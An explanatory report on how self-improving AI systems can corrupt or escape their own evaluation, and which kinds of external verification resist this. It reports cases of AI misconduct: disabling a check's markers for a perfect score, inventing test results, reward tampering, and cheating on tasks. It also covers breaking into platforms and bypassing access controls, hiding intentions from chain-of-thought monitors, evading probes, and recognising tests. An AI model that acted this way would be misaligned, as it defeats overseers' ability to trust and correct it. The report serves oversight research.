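The same reasoning works for a common training method in which each rating makes the rated action more or less likely. Let $q$ be the action the agent asks about, $a$ the action it takes, $A(q)$ the user's true approval and $C(a)$ the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

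$$E\big[(A(q) + C(a))\,\nabla \log \pi(q)\big] = E\big[A(q)\,\nabla \log \pi(q)\big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(q)$ is the change to the agent that makes $q$ more likely. Its average is zero, and $q$ is independent of $a$, so the tampering term drops out. If the agent always asked about the action it took, $q$ would equal $a$ and the term would stay.

The result depends on what Uesato and colleagues call a strong assumption, that tampering adds the same amount to ratings whatever the agent asks about. An agent that could arrange for high ratings only when it asks about tampering would again learn to tamper. The theory also covers only small problems in which the algorithm handles each state separately. In a 3D environment, an agent trained with the method performed well without tampering, but it needed a lot of data.

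Decoupled approval removes only the motive, so a self-modifying system that can rewrite its update rule could bring the motive back.

### Selection that keeps the evaluator's mistakes

Selection can produce misleading scores even when no agent has a motive to tamper. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate versions. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the test's random error has a standard deviation of 4, both with normal distributions. Scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 100 is on average about 12.5 points above the mean. The expected share of that lead due to real quality is

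$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 4^2} = 0.36$$

Only about 4.5 of the 12.5 points are real.

A second test on fresh tasks would expose most of the error caused by luck, because lucky scores rarely repeat. Systematic errors are harder to find. If a test always gives 4 extra points to code with tidy comments, a retest will give them again. Versions with tidy comments are kept, and their successors inherit the trait as though it were a real improvement.

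Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of letting a model select among its own programs, without any training. A small language model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them without running them. Zhou varied how many programs the judge could choose from. With one program per problem, the judge approved about 47 per cent, and 27 per cent passed the hidden tests. With 16, it approved about 88 per cent of its choices, but only 29 per cent passed. Having more programs gave the judge more chances to find one that looked right to it.

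Bad evaluation tasks can also have a lasting effect. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent modifies both a second agent and its own improvement procedure. Some evaluation tasks used security certificates that ordinary checks reject, so the evaluation rewarded bypassing the check. The modifying agent added a standing instruction to do so, which it could do without any aim of writing insecure code. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had never seen, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark.

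### Tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The clearest experimental case of tampering comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a coding agent that edits its own program. The system uses benchmark scores in place of the Gödel machine's proofs. New agents join an archive if they run and can still edit code. Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents of new ones, especially if they have few descendants so far. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a human-checked part of SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

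During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it reported six passing tests when it had run none. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that co-developed the system, adds that the agent later read its own made-up log and wrongly concluded that its code had passed.

The researchers asked the system to fix this fault in a separate run of 150 rounds, testing each agent on three tasks. Their software put markers in the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools in every model call.

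One agent scored 1.67 without cheating, after its lineage had tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results. Another removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. Without markers in the log, the check would find nothing even if the model went on inventing tool calls.

The researchers had hidden the check from the agent. The agent never edited the check, but it tampered with the check's inputs. They found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the check, so hiding it reduced gaming but did not prevent it.

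It is less clear that the agent meant to cheat. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, so it could have been an ordinary cleanup that happened to disable the check. Whatever the motive, an agent with a score of 2.0 is more likely to be selected as a parent than one with 1.67, so the next generation would tend to inherit the disabled check.

Sakana AI says its researchers caught the problem because the system keeps a traceable record of every change. The agents could not modify the process that maintains the archive, so this record was better evidence than the score, but someone still had to read the changed code. The experiment shows that such tampering can occur, but neither account reports how often it did.

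### How to count cheating

Evaluators who notice cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

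The estimate can move so far because it depends on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model completes 30 per cent of long tasks honestly, cheats on 40 per cent and fails the rest. Its success rate is 30 per cent if evaluators count cheating as failure, 50 per cent if they exclude those runs, and 70 per cent if they count cheating as success. The same tasks could therefore lie beyond the model's time horizon, exactly at it or well within it.

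METR said the June figures were not robust, and it had said in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The choice of scoring rule could still affect whether a model is restricted. A company that restricted any model with a time horizon above 24 hours would restrict this one under two of the rules, but not under the one that gives 11.3 hours. The model's cheating made the result depend on the scoring rule, although the model did not choose the rule. We cannot tell from the three figures whether the cheating involved tampering or only exploited gaps in the tasks.

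In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR later judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Errors that a system and its judge share

A judge can also approve bad work without any tampering. In Zhou's main experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. Training then made the answers the model had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. Zhou also kept a hidden check that compared each final answer with the correct one and was not used in training.

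On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 before training to 0.938 afterwards, averaged over three runs, while the share of correct answers went from 0.209 to 0.202. The model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. These tended to be shorter than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before training, and they had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic.

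Other judges accepted many of the same errors, as the run with the smallest effect across judges shows.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, if all three must accept | 44% | 55% |

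This is shared error. When Zhou used a frozen copy of the original judge to grade answers from before and after training, it accepted more of the later wrong answers, so the increase came from changes in the answers, not in the judge. Requiring agreement between companies' models would have helped only partly. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent.

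The judges' shared weakness had more to do with their method of judging than with a lack of knowledge. Qwen3-4B could solve 93 per cent of the problems itself. When Zhou told it to recompute each answer before judging, it still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2 per cent. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer biases the judge's own solution towards it. The remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding tasks, committing to an answer first made the smallest model's verdicts less accurate.

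Zhou chose conditions in which a large gap was possible. If $E$ is the share of correct answers, and the judge accepts a share $T$ of correct answers and $F$ of wrong ones, its pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

$$E\,T + (1-E)\,F - E \;\le\; 1 - E$$

Little inflation is therefore possible when a model is usually right. Zhou lowered accuracy by making the model answer without reasoning first. When models could reason step by step, they got 76 to 88 per cent right, and the gap fell from 0.735 to between 0.086 and 0.125. The effect was also inconsistent when another model, Gemma-3-12B, was used in both roles. The pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

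### Tests that were too weak

In some experiments, the evaluator lacked the information or coverage needed to tell success from failure. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that write control programs for robots, try them out and save useful code and notes for later tasks. In one set-up, the agents practised in simulation with no instructions or judge, so each had to build its own test of success.

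One agent, running on Claude Opus 5, built a test of whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the test on only 16 episodes, and in the three that failed, nothing had moved. The test could therefore classify all 16 correctly by detecting movement, without recognising a correct placement. The test later classified 699 attempts as successful, and about 91 per cent of those classifications were wrong. Each attempt ended once it was classified as a success, so 637 attempts stopped without another try at grasping. The agent saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session.

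That run succeeded on 4.6 per cent of its final tests. Two runs with the same set-up but without that test succeeded on 15.5 and 23.6 per cent. The test is a plausible cause of the difference, but Wang and colleagues warn that results vary widely between identical runs, and two runs of another model differed by 20.9 points.

The agent had complete control over its evaluator, but it gained nothing from the false passes and did worse because of them. The false passes therefore reflect a weak test, not an agent cheating for reward. Forbidding the agent to edit the test after the first session would only have preserved the mistake.

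Agents in the same study also made tests easier by choosing the conditions. On physical robots, an external evaluator compared images from before and after each attempt. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row, but the agent reset the scene between attempts. Six practice runs reached ten in a row, and a human operator then set up ten new scenes for each. Only one run succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on four each.

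One task was to push a T-shaped block into position. Only 10 of one agent's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Because the agent rarely gave itself a hard start, its practice results could have been misleading even if the evaluator judged every attempt correctly.

Automatic tests can also be too lenient when a verifier writes them without knowing the real ones. *OpenSkill* (2026) examined 33 cases in which such a verifier disagreed with the real tests. In 25 of them, the verifier passed work that failed the real tests, and in the other 8 it failed work that passed them. The false passes had several causes, including tests that checked an answer's format but not the computation behind it. In five of the eight false failures, the verifier's own test machinery had broken.

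Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, investigated whether a better judge could make up for missing information. An agent repeatedly changed a product whose success depended on how simulated users responded, but it could not access the simulation. They compared accepting changes based on the agent's own verdict, the verdict of a strong judge that read the product and the changes, and the simulated users' response.

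The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although in 56 per cent of them the users' response stayed level or got worse. Its claims had no value as evidence because it made them regardless of the outcome. When the agent's own verdict determined which changes to keep, the loop accepted every change and lost 19 per cent of the best result it had reached. The strong judge was little better. Of the changes it accepted, 44 per cent made results worse, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements.

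The same judge made no false acceptances on a second task, where it could see from the product itself whether a change had worked. So its failure on the first task came mainly from missing information. Park and Choi also tried telling the agent only whether the simulated users' response had led to acceptance, without the figures. The average result was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the figures. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes, and little from more detailed feedback. The paper is a draft report of a pilot study with one agent, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the contrast between the two tasks.

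### Closed loops and loops with outside verification

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) calls a training loop closed to the extent that its targets, evaluators and evidence come from one family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. A loop can stay open without people in it, because an agent working alone can still discover that it is wrong by reading instruments and running experiments.

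Zhou's experiments compared closed training, which rewarded the judge's approval, with externally verified training, which rewarded matching the correct answer. Both used the same model, data and algorithm. Closed training raised the pass rate by 0.14 and left accuracy flat. Externally verified training raised accuracy by 0.03 and left the gap between pass rate and accuracy almost unchanged.

Zhou also had the judge work out its own answer without seeing the model's, then rewarded the model if the two matched. In three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the model's accuracy barely changed. Better verification prevented false gains in these experiments but improved accuracy only slightly, if at all.

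How much outside information a loop needs depends on how it accumulates. In Zenil and colleagues' simplest model, each new version of a system mixes the previous version with a share $\alpha_s$ of outside data. The part of the original error that remains after $t$ cycles is

$$\beta_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - \alpha_s)$$

Suppose the share of outside data in cycle $s$ is $1/(s+1)$. It starts at one half and falls to 1 per cent by cycle 99, when only 1 per cent of the original error remains. If the share is $1/(s+1)^2$ instead, it falls to 0.01 per cent by cycle 99, and 50.5 per cent of the error remains. The error in this second loop never falls below half its original size, however long the loop runs. The share shrinks towards zero in both loops, but its sum over all cycles grows without limit only in the first. The model assumes accurate outside data and perfect mixing, so real systems would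 probably need more outside data.

Systems can also bypass outside verification. In SEAR's simulations, each agent submitted a finished program to a separate judge, which tested it from hidden starting positions and ignored the program's own reports of success. Some agents still got around this separation, for example by reading object shapes from files they could access.

Many published claims of self-improvement lack the checks that would reveal such problems. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60 per cent reported results on tasks not used for selection, and 22 per cent evaluated two or more reruns of the whole loop. In a smaller, hand-coded sample, the figures were 45 and 14 per cent. Chen and colleagues add that new tasks are not enough if the final grader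 makes the same systematic errors as the judge that guided development; such a grader would have passed Zhou's wrong answers.

Reruns matter because these failures do not appear every time. The faulty placement test appeared in only one of the three comparable robot runs. A researcher who had tried self-play with Gemma just once would have had a two in five chance of seeing no inflation.

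## Which kinds of evidence come closest to being external

The outside checks in those studies ranged from an answer key to a traceable record of code changes. Companies that build large AI systems also use network monitors, proofs, the models' written reasoning and human reviewers. The system can influence each kind of check in different ways, and each can reveal only some of the facts that matter for safety. Whether anyone must act on the results usually depends more on the organisation than on the kind of check.

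### Physical measurements and tamper-evident records

A physical sensor responds to the world directly, but that may not be enough to keep its readings outside an AI system's control. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in 2021, gives the example of an AI system that runs a vault holding a diamond. People choose among the system's plans by looking at the camera footage it predicts for each. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it but place something in front of the camera so that the footage looks the same.

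To predict the footage, the AI may have to work out where the diamond goes. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked how to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using what the AI has worked out. But the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the footage would believe. The two kinds of reporter differ when the footage is misleading, but they give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases cannot separate them. Christiano and colleagues found no training method that would reliably produce a reporter that uses what the AI has worked out.

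*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, later turned this into a task that could be scored. It introduced four text data sets in which several measurements track a single outcome. When every measurement is positive, either the outcome occurred or the measurements were tampered with. The paper's detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the data sets but fell short of the best possible performance. A company would do better to choose a sensor that the system cannot fool than to rely on detecting tampering afterwards.

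Network traffic is promising evidence because an agent that sends data out of a test environment has to move it across the boundary, where a monitor can measure it without relying on the agent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used such monitoring to detect unusual data leaving a test system and contained the incident within an hour. A monitor can show that data left, but not why the agent sent it, and encryption may hide the contents. An agent that can administer the network equipment could also interfere with the monitor.

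Tamper-evident records protect a reading after someone has made it. A common design links the entries in a chain:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a log entry, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly match with a different text. Each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry. If an auditor holds the fingerprint for entry 1,000, an agent cannot change entry 12 without the auditor being able to detect it, because the fingerprints would no longer match. Like write-once storage, the chain does not protect against entries that were false or missing from the start. Infosecurity Magazine therefore recommends that a separate policy layer, rather than the model, decide and record whether each action is allowed.

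The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training advanced models, published in late September 2026, recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts. A company that owns the storage can still withhold the transcripts from outsiders.

Good records don't guarantee a quick response either. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal. The agency Services Australia did not receive notice until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

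### Formal rules and proof checkers

A proof checker reads a formal proof and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. Even if a system writes both a program and the proof that the program meets a specification, it can get a false proof accepted only if the checker, its axioms or the computer that runs it is faulty. A checker can be small enough for people to examine closely, which makes it one of the most external channels available.

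The proof covers only what the specification requires. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program and demands a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that returns an empty list every time meets this requirement. The company has to demand more:

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \text{ is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of } x$$

The second requirement rules out the empty list. If the system writes the specification, it chooses which fact the channel measures, so people have to write the specification themselves or at least understand it.

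Faults also concentrate in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems whose designers had proved important parts correct. They found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols. The bugs came from false assumptions about the surrounding software, among other things, and could still give users wrong results.

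Formal proofs can establish some safety facts, such as that an agent's harness never opens a network connection without approval. But no one has an accepted formal definition of "does not mislead its users", and a proof about the harness's code does not cover which requests the model will make. Acting on the result of a proof check is easier, because software can reject any update that lacks a valid proof. Whoever administers that software can still waive the requirement, and a company may be tempted to do so when the checker blocks useful updates.

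### Held-out tests and evaluation awareness

A held-out test uses tasks that no one used to train or select the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests, which OpenAI built after it finished training Astra. In the first, a monitoring model had just refused to let the agent run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the agent met obstacles such as access-denied errors. Sol looked for a way past them in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent.

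Astra could not have learned these particular tasks in training, but it could still have recognised them as tests. This ability, called evaluation awareness, was already clear in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and real interactions. For a randomly chosen test and real interaction, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

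The same year, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, on a way to reduce covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that teaching the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming cut its rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. It warns that the model may also have become better at recognising tests, which could have affected the result. The drop therefore shows that o3 behaved better when tested, but is weaker evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use.

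Apollo faced the same difficulty with Astra in 2026. In one of its tests, a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples from Astra at very high reasoning effort, and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort, mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, an older model, at very high effort. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

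Building tests from real work can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra separately continue it with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. When a judge model compared Astra's continuations with the originals, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected for a perfect simulation.

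Astra still showed signs of recognising the simulation in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Among tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, so expressed awareness does not seem to explain the improvement. But OpenAI found these signs by searching the models' written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The check on how far to trust the test therefore also depends on evidence that the model influences.

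Evidence of bad behaviour can also be weaker when a model recognises that it is being tested. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In many runs it considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. AISI was still investigating, but noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

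Held-out tests can cover a wide range of behaviour, and companies can attach firm consequences to the results. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff could use it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's training guidelines also call for limits on how often models recognise tests, and for blocking training when a model exceeds them. A limit on how often models say they recognise a test could backfire, because a version that recognises tests without saying so would pass.

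### Written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The system writes every word, so this evidence is far from external. It is still useful because a model that can't solve a hard problem without these steps has to write down some of its real reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models planning to subvert a coding task often wrote this explicitly, and that a second model could flag these plans.

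Penalising the model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning can train it to hide its cheating. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6, cheating earns 1, and a flag subtracts 1. Cheating openly then earns nothing, but cheating without writing about it still earns 1, more than honest work. In its experiments, OpenAI found that penalising flagged reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intentions.

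Hiding also makes a clean reading weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 90 of those and 18 of the 900 honest runs. Of the 892 runs without a flag, about 1.1 per cent involve cheating. If training leaves the cheating rate and the number of false flags unchanged, but the monitor now flags only 5 of the 100 cheating runs, that share rises to 9.7 per cent, almost the same as the 10 per cent rate across all runs. The training has created a causal path from the reading back to the system, which can now change the reading without changing its conduct.

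This is why OpenAI's training guidelines say that automated graders, the models that score runs during training, should not have access to the reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents the guidelines as early steps towards a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument about the risks of a training run. The separation can fail by accident, as it did when graders had access to the reasoning of some recent models. The safety nonprofit Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence about this case in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no sign of serious damage to monitoring.

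Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning removes the most direct pressure to conceal cheating there, but some pressure remains. If engineers fix a flawed task whenever a monitor flags cheating, versions of the model that cheat without revealing it in their reasoning keep earning rewards from flawed tasks.

Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that the model's monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, has decreased. Astra wrote less reasoning than Sol, and sometimes almost none. The gap in monitorability mostly closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but in some tests Astra still gave plausible reasons that left out what had influenced its answer.

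Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models ordinary problems with an extra instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When told to think about something else, Astra could fill its reasoning with an unrelated scene and still answer a factual question correctly.

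Earlier results had been more reassuring. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3 per cent of its reasoning at a length of 10,000 characters. The figure is not directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder to control. But reinforcement learning made models in the underlying study much worse at controlling their reasoning, whereas Astra got better at it during such training. OpenAI has not identified the cause. It is fairly confident that graders did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that the model's architecture is not the cause.

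Astra's architecture has still worried some researchers. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing out its reasoning. The experts Fortune (2026) spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

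Monitors do better when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a copy of its own systems, Astra evaded a monitor that saw only the reasoning much more often than Sol did, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that saw everything. OpenAI's production monitor also determines which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team, and Astra sometimes kept its actions below that threshold. Even if an alert is accurate, the security team may see it too late to stop anything if it waits in a queue.

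These tests told Astra to evade monitoring, so they measure ability more than inclination. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. Tasks that require long written reasoning therefore remain the easiest to monitor this way, but Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI says that if monitorability keeps falling at this rate, it would soon lose much of its confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but has not said what the limit is.

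### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and output. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In a simple case, it computes

$$m = \sigma(w^\top z)$$

where $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ a set of weights fitted to labelled examples, and $\sigma$ a function that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. A probe can respond to something the model never writes down. It can detect only patterns that resemble its examples, however, so someone has to know from another source which examples involved deception or cheating.

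A model has no obvious way to choose its activations the way it chooses its words, but training can change them. If engineers penalise the model for a high probe reading, training may move the activations away from the direction the probe measures while other activations carry the same information. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) found that attackers who optimised inputs against such monitors could often preserve the harmful behaviour while keeping the monitor's reading normal. Probes therefore need the same separation from training as written reasoning does.

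If a system changes its own weights, a probe fitted to one version may not work on the next. The company then has to refit the probe using labels that the system did not influence. Gong and colleagues warn that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it previously selected, they may reinforce its blind spots from one round to the next.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read whole transcripts. Serious alerts go to people. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more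 than 30 hours before they breached the company. In a real incident in September, the system flagged within 15 minutes a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence because the developers could not have tuned the system to it beforehand.

### Reviewers who depend on AI

Human reviewers can consider almost any fact about safety, including ones nobody thought to put in a test, but their time is limited. OpenAI points out that people cannot practically check 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer, so reviewers increasingly depend on AI summaries of what to look at. A reviewer who opens 5 of 50 changed files at random has a 10 per cent chance of opening the one with a fault, but if she opens the five that the system's summary recommends, the system determines that chance.

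Training a model on reviewers' approval can make their judgments less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way and asked people to judge the answers under time limits. The answers became more convincing but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming tasks. Zhou found the same pattern with AI judges.

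An AI system may also persuade its reviewers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A reviewer who can inspect code and run tests is in a stronger position than someone deciding whether to donate, but the study suggests that expertise in argument gives little protection. Reviewers would be less exposed to persuasion if they judged the files and test results before reading the system's explanation.

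A reviewer's employer decides what she can see and whether her verdict has any effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The reviews can therefore stop a model from advancing, but they are run by the same organisation that wants to release it.

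### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can examine unpublished material that ordinary outside testers miss. Apollo, for example, had three days to test Astra before its release and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. It compared Astra's test awareness with GPT-5.5's rather than Sol's because it could not read Sol's reasoning. OpenAI has given several outside organisations direct access to models' reasoning so they could look for scheming and deliberate underperformance.

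In summer 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week pilot. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found weaknesses that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

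OpenAI then signed longer agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to the commentator thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The terms below also cover the consultancy Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, which Tom's Guide describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

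| Evaluator | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | Work only on the premises, on OpenAI's devices; OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
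| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models, alignment tests and their results | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays for the work, and standards for access and reporting are unsettled |

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. None of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired object that the structure makes it easy for the company to conceal what it wants to conceal. Apollo's terms answer this in part, since it can at least say that a redaction or a refused confirmation weakened its findings.

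Accenture's involvement is a different concern because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

All of these arrangements are voluntary, so the companies can narrow them or decline to renew them. The AI system can't do that, but it can influence the evaluators if it writes the code summaries they read, runs the monitors whose records they receive, or helps staff choose what to show them. Evaluators who can take raw records and pick their own samples are much closer to external.

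### Audits required by law

A law can stop a company from ending an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The platforms still choose and pay the auditors. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access. Companies cannot revoke this power, although it does not amount to a regular audit.

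Who chooses and pays the auditor matters even when the audit is compulsory. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Under the usual system, factories picked and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it does not show how much each one contributed.

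*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that current AI oversight fails because it depends on the developer's cooperation. Internal teams have deep access but answer to the company, while regulators are independent but see only what the company reports. Sawaf points to financial audits, drug approval and bank supervision as fields where outsiders have inside access, and proposes an outside judgement layer connected to the AI system while it runs. His diagnosis fits the voluntary arrangements well but the AI Act less well, because refusing access under the Act can be costly. Even so, inspectors still need some way to tell whether the company has given them the right model and complete records.

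Sawaf also objects to oversight that runs on the same computing hardware as the system it judges. As with the recorder on the system's own circuit board, sharing hardware matters only if it gives the system a way to affect the oversight. The shared authority he criticises weakens internal review more, because the same executives can both approve the system and end the review.

Proof checkers and well-placed sensors come closest to being external, but they cover few of the facts a company needs. Written reasoning covers many more, but it is less external because the system itself writes it. Outside evaluators can combine several sources of evidence, as long as their access doesn't depend on the system or on the company's continued goodwill.

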